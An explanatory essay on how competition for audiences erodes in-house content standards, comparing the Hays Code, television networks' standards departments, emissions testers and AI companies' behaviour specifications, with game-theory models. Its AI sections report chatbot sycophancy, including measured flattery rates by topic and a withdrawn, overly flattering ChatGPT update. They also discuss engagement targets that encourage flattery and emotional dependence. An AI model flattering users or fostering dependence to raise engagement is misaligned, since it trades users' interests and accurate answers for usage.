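# How competition for engagement erodes in-house content standards: film, television and AI

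## What in-house content standards are and what it means for them to erode

An in-house content standard is a rule that a company or its trade association sets, with no law requiring it, on what the company's products may show, say or do. Hollywood's studios made films under the Production Code, better known as the Hays Code, from the 1930s to the 1960s. American television stations had a shared code from 1952, and the national networks also had their own departments that checked scripts, programmes and advertisements before broadcast. AI companies now write similar rules for their chatbots, about flattery, sexual content and emotional dependence among other things.

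In each of these industries, the firms that maintain the rules also compete for people's time. A rule that drives away part of the audience puts the firm at a disadvantage, especially when a rival offers what the rule forbids. Erosion is the weakening of a standard over time, through looser rules, weaker enforcement or both. Competition is one possible cause, but it is hard to distinguish from others.

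### Law, industry codes and company rules

Law binds every firm in a market, and only a legislature, an agency or a court can change it. An industry code is a set of content standards that competing firms share and their trade association administers. It binds only the firms that join. More than 67 percent of American television stations subscribed to the code of the National Association of Broadcasters, according to *Standards and Practices*, an encyclopedia entry on the networks' censors. Each station outside the code was an unbound rival, meaning a competitor for the same audience that is not subject to the standard. A company's own rules bind only that company, and its managers can rewrite them without asking anyone.

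In practice these restraints overlap. A network's standards department checked everything except news against the law, the network's policies, the facts and community standards. Producers often call the department's staff network censors. Networks ran these checks partly because they feared that an offended audience would demand government intervention. Such a regulatory threat, meaning a credible prospect that government will impose rules if an industry does not restrain itself, can discipline firms before any law exists.

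Antitrust law can also undo an industry code, because the code is an agreement among competitors. In 1982 the broadcasters' association settled a Justice Department suit by accepting a decree that abolished the code's limits on commercials. The networks already had their own written standards, and from then on they relied on those alone. One network's own decision to run fewer commercials would generally not raise an antitrust problem, because it involves no agreement.

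In *Self-Regulation and the Media*, Campbell (1999) reviewed self-regulation in broadcasting, children's advertising, news, alcohol advertising, comic books, films and video games. She concluded that it seldom achieves what its advocates promise, though it has sometimes been a useful supplement to government rules. She traced its success or failure to five factors: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, whether anyone can measure compliance, public participation, and the industry's structure.

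### Behaviour specifications for AI models

A behaviour specification is an AI company's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the first draft of its specification in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The document ranks instructions by authority. Users and outside developers cannot override the top rules, but either can change many of the lower ones, which are defaults. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The equivalent section of the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), barred models from pursuing revenue or upselling but did not mention time on site, so the text has become stricter. The August 2026 revision added to the rules for users under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains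 that, under this revision, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them or "encourage emotional dependence".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* introduced the current version in January 2026 as a crucial part of training. *Claude's Constitution* describes the text as the "final authority" on what the company wants Claude to be, and Anthropic intends its other guidance and training to agree with it. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also should not try to encourage heavy engagement with or reliance on itself when this does not serve the person's genuine interest. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

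### How a standard can fail while its text stays the same

Any system of rules needs someone to write the rules, detect violations and impose sanctions. In early American radio, the engineer did the last two. From 1921, engineers had instructions to use an emergency switch if a performer strayed into language or topics that the broadcaster considered unsuitable, and the networks later kept an organist ready in a standby studio. In 1932, a spokesman for the administration reportedly said "damn" while describing progress against the Depression, and listeners across the country heard organ arpeggios instead. This standard could have eroded without any change to the rule's wording if the broadcaster had begun to interpret "unsuitable" more leniently, if the engineer had stopped listening, or if a manager had told him to leave the switch alone when the performer was popular.

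Weaknesses in a standard's wording often show only when a company faces a case it would rather allow. OpenAI's commitment depends on how the company interprets "non-beneficial", because someone there has to decide when time spent with a chatbot is good for a person. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. There may be good reasons for both choices, but a company under pressure could take a generous view of what benefits users, or move a product outside the document's scope, without changing the text.

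Detection costs money, so it is easy to cut. By 1985 a traditional network's standards department had at least 80 people, who reviewed each episode of every series in script and again during recording. Later, after the networks had changed owners, cable had grown and the government had deregulated, the departments stopped checking every episode of an established series. *Standards and Practices* notes that the editors' essential responsibilities remained the same. Producers of established series therefore had much the same duties as before, but the departments were less likely to check whether they met them.

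AI companies cannot have staff read every reply, so they test samples and use software to grade them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite, which uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the specification's statements as possible. *SpecEval* (2025) is a separate attempt to measure how closely models follow such documents. Anthropic has published a measurement of flattery, which Willison (2026) quotes. It used an automatic classifier to assess conversations in which people sought personal guidance, checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of the conversations, but in 25 percent of those on relationships and 38 percent of those on spirituality. So the model departs from the written rule most often where a person may be most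 invested in the answer. A single measurement cannot show erosion, which would require a later measurement, taken the same way, with a worse result.

Hollywood's Production Code Administration, which enforced the film code, could punish a violation by keeping the film out of the main cinemas. A company that enforces its own specification has to act against its own product, by retraining a model or withdrawing it, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe a smaller correction, which reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one model's replies. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the specification, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the document until they agree. Either change removes the inconsistency, but changing the document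 may be much cheaper.

### What engagement is and why companies want it

Engagement is how much and how often people watch or use a product. Television measured it by ratings. Chatbot companies can count return visits, time spent and clicks of approval, and they can do so for each new version of a model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a technical paper on improving chatbots already in public use, sets out one way. For every model update its developers run an A/B test, a trial in which different users get different versions of a product and the company compares their behaviour. They report two quantities. Breadth records how regularly people turn up. For user *i* and period *d*, let $Y_{i,d}$ equal 1 if the person used the product and 0 if not. With $n_g$ users in a group and a set $\mathcal{D}$ of periods, breadth is the average

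$$\text{breadth}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d} Y_{i,d}.$$

Depth is the average amount of use, $S_i$, among people who used the product at all, or $E[S_i \mid S_i > 0]$. The main result for either quantity is the lift, the percentage by which the test group's average, $T$, exceeds the control group's, $C$, or $100\,(T - C)/C$.

If people in the control group appear on 20 percent of days and people with the new model on 21 percent, the lift in breadth is 5 percent. Depth can rise even when the product loses a user. If one person uses a chatbot for two hours a week and another for ten, depth is six hours. If the first person then gives up the product, depth rises to ten, although breadth falls. Neither formula measures whether the hours did anybody any good, which is what OpenAI's phrase about time on site depends on.

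Advertisers pay for an audience, so a company that lives on advertising wants a large one that stays. This could also support standards. According to *Standards and Practices*, the primary purpose of the networks' standards departments was to protect the audience that the networks delivered to advertisers, and a mass audience includes people who take offence easily. The cable channel HBO, which sold subscriptions, needed only the households willing to pay for it, so it could show material that would have driven others away. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions needs people to keep using the app, since those who stop will presumably cancel before long. Investors buy a share of future income, and in a young company a growing number of active users is early evidence of that income, so even users who pay nothing are valuable to a firm that needs to raise money.

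Advertising has now reached chatbots too. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, a commentary on the company's turn to advertising, warns that if a company tunes a model to earn advertising revenue, users have little reason to trust that accuracy comes before profit. Flattery could also help earn that revenue by bringing users back. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but these point to a conflict between a rule against flattery and a target for return visits.

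### Telling erosion from a change in public taste

Standards can also loosen because audiences' views change, so a looser standard does not prove that competition loosened it. By 1990, hardly any viewers would have wanted a network to enforce the manners of 1930. *Standards and Practices* attributes the changes in American television to both society and the media industries, without settling how much each contributed.

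Timing helps somewhat in telling whether competition or changing taste loosened a standard. If competition is the cause, the standard should loosen soon after a rival arrives or an audience shrinks, even when surveys show no change in public opinion. If taste is the cause, opinion should shift first, and standards should follow even where no new rival has appeared. In American television, HBO ran series with language, sex and violence that the broadcast networks would have refused, other cable channels followed, and the broadcast networks then relaxed some of their own rules. That order fits competition, but it fits almost as well with a public that was growing used to such material, which HBO happened to serve first. Because a rival's success is also evidence of public taste, dates alone will seldom show which was the cause.

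Comparing firms gives better evidence of whether taste or competition is driving the change. Companies that serve the same public should loosen their standards at about the same pace if taste is the cause, but under competition the first to loosen, and the ones that go furthest, should be those losing the most people to a rival without such standards. For AI, one could compare a company that sells mainly to businesses with one that competes directly against companion chatbots, which are products designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. But firms rarely serve the same public. HBO's viewers, for example, had chosen it and paid for it. Subscription channels also kept some restraints even without advertisers. Showtime toned down parts of the British series *Queer as Folk* when it adapted the show for Americans, apparently because of what it thought its audience would accept.

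The best evidence probably comes from cases where an outside event removes a sanction, because public taste does not change on the day a court rules. If products change quickly afterwards, the sanction was restraining firms, whereas if they hardly change, the standard described what firms would have done anyway. The 1982 decree on commercials is especially useful because it is hard to believe that viewers had started to want more advertising, so a rise in commercial time after the decree would suggest that firms were pursuing revenue.

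In AI, a third explanation for a change in standards is that the company has learned from experience. AI companies revise their specifications every few months, too often for shifts in public taste to explain much. OpenAI lists public feedback, problems that turn up in development, policy changes and new products among its usual reasons. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company dropped a rule because the rule blocked harmless requests or to win users back. The October 2025 Model Spec gives outside developers wide latitude because OpenAI expects those who over-restrict their users to be "less competitive in an open market". Competition can remove pointless restrictions this way, but it may remove useful ones too. OpenAI's written rules on emotional dependence have so far grown stricter, so any erosion there would have to show in enforcement or in the models' behaviour.

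### Chronology, 1930–2026

- 1930: Hollywood's trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, adopts the Production Code.
- 1934: The association sets up the Production Code Administration.
- 1935: A code for American radio comes into operation.
- 1952: The National Association of Broadcasters' Television Code takes effect.
- 1968: The film industry replaces the Production Code with age-based ratings.
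- 1972: HBO begins broadcasting to subscribers.
- 1976: A federal judge rules that the "family hour", an early-evening period the networks kept for family viewing, violated the First Amendment. The broadcasters suspend their code's programme standards.
- 1982: The antitrust settlement ends the code's limits on commercials.
- 1999: HBO launches *The Sopranos*. *The Shield* follows on the cable channel FX in 2002.
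- 2023: Anthropic publishes its first constitution for Claude.
- 2024: OpenAI publishes the first draft of its Model Spec.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws the flattering ChatGPT update.
- October 2025: OpenAI adds a section to the Model Spec that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.
- January 2026: Anthropic publishes its new constitution.
- March 2026: OpenAI releases its tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.
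- August 2026: OpenAI tightens the Model Spec's rules on relationships between chatbots and teenagers.

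## Why competition for an audience can pull standards down

Two firms may both abandon a content standard even if each would prefer that everyone kept it. Economists explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but if both break it, they end up worse off than if both had kept it. A small example with invented payoffs shows what the outcome depends on.

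### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two broadcasters of equal size decide each season whether to keep a rule against graphic violence. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that broadcaster attracts some of its rival's viewers and earns 14, while the rival earns 3. If both drop it, each earns 6, because both drive away some viewers and advertisers and neither gains an advantage.

| One firm's earnings | Rival strict | Rival loose |
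|---|---|---|
| Firm strict | 10 | 3 |
| Firm loose | 14 | 6 |

In a single season, a firm earns more by loosening its standards, whether its rival keeps its own (14 rather than 10) or loosens too (6 rather than 3). The rival has the same payoffs, so both loosen and each earns 6. This can happen even if neither firm dislikes the standards. A CBS executive who would restrain violence only if rivals did had in effect ranked 10 (everyone restrains) above 6 (everyone loosens), and 6 above 3 (only CBS restrains).

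Broadcasters meet season after season, however, and this gives them a way to punish each other. Suppose each firm keeps the rule until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Write *R* for the payoff when both are strict, *P* when both are loose, and *T* for the firm that loosens alone. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of income next season, allowing for interest and for the chance that the firm will not be around to collect it. Permanent strictness is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Loosening brings *T* once and *P* in every later season. Strictness is at least as good when

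$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{14-10}{14-6} = 0.5.$$

So restraint can last if both firms value next season's income at least half as highly as this season's. It need not last, because a firm that expects its rival to be loose still gains nothing by being strict alone. The calculation assumes that each firm notices a breach within one season. If noticing takes two seasons, the loose firm collects 14 twice and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Broadcasters can watch each other's programmes, but AI firms would find it much harder to see how often a rival's chatbot flatters people.

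A penalty can keep firms strict even when they are impatient. Suppose any firm that loosens its standards is fined 4. If its rival stays strict, the firm earns 10 whether it loosens or not. If its rival loosens, the firm earns 2 by loosening and 3 by staying strict. Loosening therefore never earns it more, and with any fine above 4, staying strict is the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty could also be lost advertising or exclusion from a trade association.

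If an unbound rival enters, such as a cable channel outside the broadcasters' code, it draws viewers away from the two strict firms, which now earn 7 each. A firm that loosens alone has to share the viewers it attracts with the rival, so it earns 13. If the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold becomes (13 − 7)/(13 − 6), or about 0.86, and the fine needed rises to 6. With year-long seasons, a firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year and sees a one-in-ten chance of going out of business each year has a δ of about 0.82, so it breaks an agreement it would have kept before the rival entered.

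The agreement is also worth less to the firms that made it. Each firm used to earn 4 more when both were strict than when both were loose, and now it earns only 1 more. Their combined income used to be 20 when both were strict and 17 when one loosened. With the outsider present, those totals are 14 and 16, so even a trade association that cared only about its members' combined income would have a reason to let one of them loosen. The exact figures assume that the outsider doesn't change the payoff of 6 that each firm gets when both are loose. If the outsider cut that payoff to 5, the threshold would be 0.75, still well above 0.5.

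### Owners who would rather keep the standard

Firms in this game care only about earnings. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, considers owners who also value ethical conduct and will give up some income for it. He treats ethics as a normal good, which people buy more of as they get richer. When competitors save money through conduct the owner disapproves of, prices fall, the owner's income falls with them, and the owner gives up less income for ethical conduct. In the game, an owner who would pay 5 to keep the standard acts as if facing a fine of 5 and stays strict. The unbound rival raises the cost of staying strict to 6 and also makes the owner poorer, and so probably willing to pay less than 5.

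Shleifer's cases are child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. Content standards are most like the university case, because in both the disputed conduct brings in revenue instead of saving costs. They also resemble his corruption case, in which an official takes a bribe to lower somebody's taxes and neither reports it because both gain. A person who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has just as little reason to complain. The European Journalism Observatory's *Vicious Circle* suggests that Shleifer's principle probably holds for people who work in the media as well.

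Shleifer argues that persuasion works mainly on firms that earn rents, which are profits beyond what they need to stay in business. Protesters can influence Nike because its brand earns such profits, but they have little influence over a subcontractor that earns none. He doubts that markets correct themselves in time, because a firm that waits for public opinion to change may fail first. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay for more ethical behavior. He gives examples but no statistical test, so his argument explains how competition could erode a standard but not how often it does.

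Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim. Each firm in their model chooses a price and a level of strictness, *a*. Strictness does society some good, *W*(*a*), for every unit sold, and the firm gives this good a weight α relative to profit. It also costs *c*(*a*) to produce, and customers who dislike it need a discount of φ(*a*) to accept it. If firms can set prices freely, the level they choose satisfies

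$$\alpha W'(a) = c'(a) + \varphi'(a).$$

This equation does not depend on how many rivals there are or how readily customers switch. Fiercer competition makes it easier to win customers by cutting corners, but it also shrinks the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel exactly. This result holds only if people care about harm in proportion to the quantity sold and the cost of strictness rises in proportion to output.

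It also needs flexible prices. When the price is fixed, the profit on each customer stays the same however fierce the competition, so nothing offsets the temptation to relax standards. If customers prefer the laxer product, more competition then makes standards less strict, and in the limit removes them. Dewatripont and Tirole mention apps as a market where a fixed price is a good approximation. Broadcast television looks like another, since viewers paid nothing and a network could not answer a rival's violent drama by charging less. It could have shown fewer commercials, though, which take viewers' time much as a price takes their money, so the fit is imperfect.

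Their own two-firm example shows how the value of a customer matters. Two firms sell the same product at a fixed price *p* and unit cost *c*, and each serves half the market. A firm that loosens alone takes all the customers and gains (*p* − *c*)/2. Mutual strictness survives only if

$$\frac{p-c}{2} \;\le\; \alpha\,[W(a_H) - W(a_L)],$$

where $a_H$ is the strict level and $a_L$ the loose one. The right-hand side is what the harm is worth to the firm's conscience. With a profit of 6 per customer the firm has to put the harm at 3 or more, and with a profit of 20 at 10 or more. Mutual looseness is always stable, because a single strict firm would lose its customers and they would consume the loose product anyway.

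The familiar excuse that somebody else will do it if we don't seems to influence people. Dewatripont and Tirole cite an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which people could take 10 euros or give a mouse a chance to live. Many more took the money when the mouse would survive only if seven other people also gave up theirs.

Dewatripont and Tirole find that, even with flexible prices, a firm much stricter than its rivals can be unable to cover its costs. They also find that as competition intensifies, every firm converges on the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking one. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, a 2025 reply, gives this problem more weight and argues that competitive pressure helps less ethical suppliers drive out highly ethical ones. The disagreement matters less than it might for content standards, since both papers predict trouble for the strictest firm in a market.

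### Competition among emissions testers

Researchers have simulated competition between language models, but one of the most detailed studies of real firms concerns car inspections. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests conducted by 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Many of the garages also sell repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the next year.

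Bennett and colleagues counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles (an average of 1.6) and compared pass rates after adjusting for mileage, make, model, age and neighbourhood. Each additional competitor was associated with a 0.089 percentage point higher pass rate. The relevant comparison for this increase is the failure rate, which was only 7 percent. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a competitor nearby.

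Several contrasts make it harder to put the pattern down to something else about crowded areas:

- 442 facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and these did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, where the rules made a fraudulent pass easier, and almost vanished in newer ones.
- It was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often.
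- Garages in their first year responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Each extra competitor raised the established garages' pass rate by 0.073 points and the newcomers' by a further 0.22.

If the last contrast carries over to media and AI, newcomers should be the first to loosen their standards, because they have few loyal customers and, where prices are fixed, cannot attract more with a discount. New York revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 for cheating in 2010, but evidently did not punish it often enough to remove the incentive.

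The study is still only indirect evidence about content standards. Bennett and colleagues infer leniency from pass rates and concede that they cannot establish causation definitively, because garages choose where to open. The garages were also applying a legal standard, whereas a broadcaster that relaxes its own rule breaks no law and may well be more tempted to do so. The effect may not depend on fixed prices. Carmakers set their own prices, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among them to more cheating on emissions.

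### Audiences that prefer restraint

Practically every driver wants to pass an emissions test, but many viewers do not want more violence on television. This is the biggest weakness in comparing television with emissions testing. It also calls the game into question, because the game simply assumed that a competitor gains by being the only one to loosen its standards.

American television had a name for the opposite assumption, "least objectionable programming". The idea is that people first decide to watch television, then choose whatever bothers them least, so the largest audience goes to the programme that gives nobody a reason to leave. In the game, suppose a firm that loosens alone attracts new viewers but offends so many existing ones that it earns 9 instead of 14. Two strict firms then have no reason to loosen, even in a single season. If the offended viewers also move to the strict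 firm and raise its payoff from 3 to 7, strictness is the best choice whatever the rival does, and neither firm needs a code or the threat of a fine to keep its standards.

This kind of restraint depends on how many competing channels divide the audience. Suppose 90 percent of viewers will watch only mild programmes and 10 percent only strong ones. Three mild channels get 30 percent each, and none would give that up for the other 10 percent. With nine mild channels, each gets 10 percent and would do equally well by switching to strong programmes. With more than nine, one of them can gain viewers by switching. The industry then no longer has a uniform standard, even though public taste has not changed and viewers who like mild programmes can still watch them.

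Offence is also different from harm. A mass audience restrains a broadcaster because everyone sees the same programme, and what pleases one household can drive away another. A chatbot answers people one at a time, so it can flatter one person without putting off anyone else. The mass-audience argument is therefore much weaker for sycophancy than for televised violence.

Some customers will pay for strictness, which gives firms a different reason to keep it. Parents may want a service that is safe for children, and a business may want a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it in front of clients. Some firms can then sell stricter products while others sell more permissive ones. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices are fixed and customers favour the more ethical product, more competition raises standards. They also cite an experiment by Weber and Zhang in which buyers paid more to sellers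 who stood for their values, and the sellers responded by spending money on causes the buyers favoured.

Differentiation protects the strict firm better than it protects the public, because the people most at risk from a product with looser standards may be the ones who choose it. Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of a patient who wants opioids now and will suffer for it later. Similarly, someone who asks for honest advice in the morning may prefer a flattering chatbot by evening, and a company that counts return visits will record the preference for flattery more reliably than the preference for honesty.

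### Reputation and the chemical industry

A good reputation can also reward restraint, provided outsiders can tell which firms deserve one. Suppose a firm that secretly loosens its standards loses 20 if the public finds out. If discovery has probability *x*, the expected penalty is 20*x*. So *x* must be at least 0.2 to match the fine of 4 in the original game, and at least 0.3 to match the 6 needed with an unbound rival, which means even a large penalty does little to deter firms if discovery is unlikely enough.

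Reputation is even less effective when the public judges a whole industry together. Between 1980 and 1990, the decade of the disaster at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant, favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and in polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public and government do not trust. The chemical manufacturers' association adopted one, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Companies assessed themselves, no outsider had to check the results, and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

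In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme changed its members' behaviour. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer reading is that the programme did not speed up improvement. Because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, a casual observer could easily have credited the programme.

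Such comparisons are difficult because firms chose whether to join, and members may have been the firms that found pollution hardest to reduce. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* predicted a firm's membership partly from conditions at its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. The study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised the toxicity of their air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting it by 6 percent a year.

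Although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for how concentrated each branch of the industry was, neither study tested whether competition caused the programme to fail. Both studies are closer to a test of the game with the fine set at zero. For content standards, the result suggests that signing an industry code is weak evidence of restraint, and that firms with loose standards may join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Pollution can be measured, and the law required companies to report it, but there is no comparable public record of how often each company's chatbot encourages emotional dependence.

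King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety body, which was backed by a federal regulator and twice passed its findings to the regulator. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business essay, King argues more generally that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The nuclear case cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because that industry also had far fewer firms and, owing to regulation, much less competition between them.

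## The Hays Code: enforcement through control of cinemas

Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care, Hollywood's Production Code began without a penalty for companies that broke it. The big studios' trade association adopted it in March 1930, and people soon called it the Hays Code after the association's president, Will Hays. It barred films that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it" and restricted the treatment of crime, sex, drink and religion, among other subjects. The text changed little over the next four years, but by the end of 1934 the studios were following it far more closely.

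The studios had wanted their own code because they feared government censorship. In 1915 the Supreme Court had ruled that films were a business and lacked the constitutional protection given to the press, so states and cities could ban or cut them. Digital History's *Film Censorship* reports that 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills in 1922, the year the studios founded their association. Seven states and many cities had censorship boards, and according to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, places with boards accounted for more than 60 percent of the industry's American sales. Sound made the boards' cuts more expensive, because cutting a print put the picture out of sync with the soundtrack. Studios that left out what the boards would have removed saved money and gave legislators less reason to create more boards.

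### Why the code was weak before 1934

A studio that disagreed with the association's reviewers could appeal to a jury of production heads from the other studios. Koppes explains in *Show Stoppers* that the jury usually sided with the studio because each juror knew he might be the next to appeal. Studios did not have to submit their scripts until September 1931. In the autumn of 1930, Warner Bros. was sending the reviewers neither scripts nor finished films.

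Ticket sales then fell during the Depression, from 80 million a week in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, by Koppes's estimates. By 1933, four of the five largest companies were losing money. They had borrowed heavily to buy cinemas and needed cash quickly. The best source was the first-run cinemas, large city-centre venues that showed new films first, at the highest prices and mostly to adults. According to Maltby, these brought in 70 percent of revenue. Studios that depended more on neighbourhood cinemas, where families and children went, generally cooperated more with the code's reviewers, as one would expect if studios were breaching the code to attract an audience.

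The studios also watched each other. In 1932 Jason Joy, who ran the review office, read the script of MGM's *Red-Headed Woman*, a comedy in which Jean Harlow's character rises through a series of affairs and ends up rich and unpunished. He feared that other studios would look for ways of "topping this particular picture". That year a new head of production at Paramount dropped the studio's conservative policy, resolved to be "as daring as possible" and signed Mae West. When Hays complained about sex pictures, the film executive Joe Schenck told him that audiences were "not interested in namby-pamby subjects". Schenck said that if the association enforced the code, producers would abandon it, even if every state then set up a censorship board. He, at least, worried less about regulation than about losing audiences. Koppes calls this the classic problem of a cartel, and it is the same problem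 the two broadcasters faced in the game.

Maltby thinks historians have exaggerated how lawless these years were. The code led censors to make 30 to 50 percent fewer cuts, and Joy's office grew stricter over time. Early-1930s Hollywood's reputation for daring rests on about 25 films, roughly 1 percent of its output, and the association later played up the earlier disorder to make its reform look more dramatic. But the breaches were in commercially important films. When Joy left in September 1932, he counted 111 films in production and warned Hays that 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. Most of an industry's products can therefore meet a standard while those with the most money at stake breach it.

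### The boycott and the seal

Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman and former press agent, came to Hollywood in January 1932 to handle the association's publicity. He decided that the studios would respect the code only under outside pressure, and while on Hays's payroll he helped to plan a Catholic campaign against the association's member studios. In April 1934 a committee of bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose supporters signed a pledge to stay away from indecent films. Its one large boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the most stubborn of the studios, owned many cinemas. Maltby cites reports that receipts there fell by 40 percent. Koppes gives a fall of 15 to 20 percent in neighbourhood cinemas, most of them independent, and doubts that the Church could have kept up a national boycott for long. But several studios were bankrupt and could not risk one. The publicity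 also came at a bad time for the studios, because nearly forty religious and educational organisations had already called for federal regulation.

In June 1934 the association's board replaced the review office with the Production Code Administration and put Breen in charge. It also abolished the jury, so a studio could now appeal only to the board itself, which consisted of company executives in New York. Every print of an approved film carried a seal, and the member companies agreed not to distribute a film without one. In July the board added a $25,000 fine for violations, but nobody ever collected it. Maltby calls the fine "window dressing" and thinks that trying to collect it would probably have broken antitrust law.

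Breen enforced the code mainly through access to cinemas, because those the studios owned could not show a film without a seal. According to extracts from a later Supreme Court ruling, which Digital History reproduces under the wrong year as *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc. (1947)*, the five largest companies had interests in only 17 percent of the country's cinemas in 1945 (3,137 of 18,076), but these paid 45 percent of the film rental that the eight main distributors received. In the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70 percent of first-run cinemas were affiliated with the five companies, and 38 of those cities had no independent first-run cinema. A producer without a seal could still approach thousands of small cinemas, but would lose most of the places where an expensive film earned back its cost. The restriction also applied to foreign and independent producers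 who had never agreed to the code, which kept these rivals from reaching much of the audience without a seal.

In 1934 the studios agreed that their cinemas would turn away films without a seal, and they let someone other than their own production heads decide which films got one. The same companies had owned the cinemas in 1932, so ownership alone was not enough. The seal also made any breach obvious to everybody. Obeying became easier as audiences returned, perhaps to 80 million a week by 1936, so the seal does not fully explain the calm that followed.

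### From script to seal: *His Girl Friday*

By 1939 the procedure was routine. That summer Columbia sent Breen a draft script of *His Girl Friday*, a remake of the newspaper comedy *The Front Page*. According to Maltby, Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of the studio, on 24 August that the script was acceptable with a few exceptions. He wanted Columbia to take out the word "lousy" and any suggestion that the character Mollie Malloy was a prostitute.

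His other points were about what censors elsewhere would do. British censors would not pass a film with an insane character, which was a problem for the part of Earl Williams, a condemned man. Places without the death penalty nearly always cut scenes of a gallows, so he advised Columbia to shoot an alternative. Some boards would probably delete a line about "doing away with the profit system". In a separate letter, Breen warned that the story might offend newspapermen. The code did not forbid this, but the association tried to avoid making enemies of influential people.

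Five days later Breen met the producer, Sam Briskin, and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to make Williams "a confused soul" instead of a madman and to cut the drunken reporters. After filming, the studio had to submit the finished print to Breen's office for its seal. Refusing a seal was Breen's only formal power, so everything before this was officially advice. But studios had good reason to settle early, because changing a line cost far less than reshooting a scene. Writers often put in material they expected to lose, to have something to trade. They also became skilled at implying what they could not show, in ways that adults would understand and children would miss.

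### The courts remove two supports

The Justice Department had sued the studios in 1938 for restraining competition. The U.S. Supreme Court issued the main decision in the case, *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, in 1948, and the five largest companies had to give up their cinemas. They did so slowly. According to *The Film Industry in the Late 1950s*, MGM did not separate from its parent company's chain until March 1959, well after the others. The justices were concerned with who got the profitable first runs, and remarked that the case was not about what the public would be allowed to see. But the decision affected that too, because a cinema's new owner had not promised to refuse films without a seal and could book whatever seemed likely to sell.

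In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) the Court also weakened the threat of state censorship. The case concerned *The Miracle*, a forty-minute Italian film about a peasant woman who believes that Saint Joseph has made her pregnant. New York's censors had licensed it, but the state withdrew the licence after Catholic leaders protested, and the distributor, Joseph Burstyn, sued. The justices held unanimously that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covers films and that a state could not ban one for being "sacrilegious". *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film censorship in the 1950s, describes later cases in which courts rejected "immoral" and several similar grounds for a ban. The number of active censorship boards fell from seven state and several dozen local ones in the early 1950s to four state and ten local ones by 1965.

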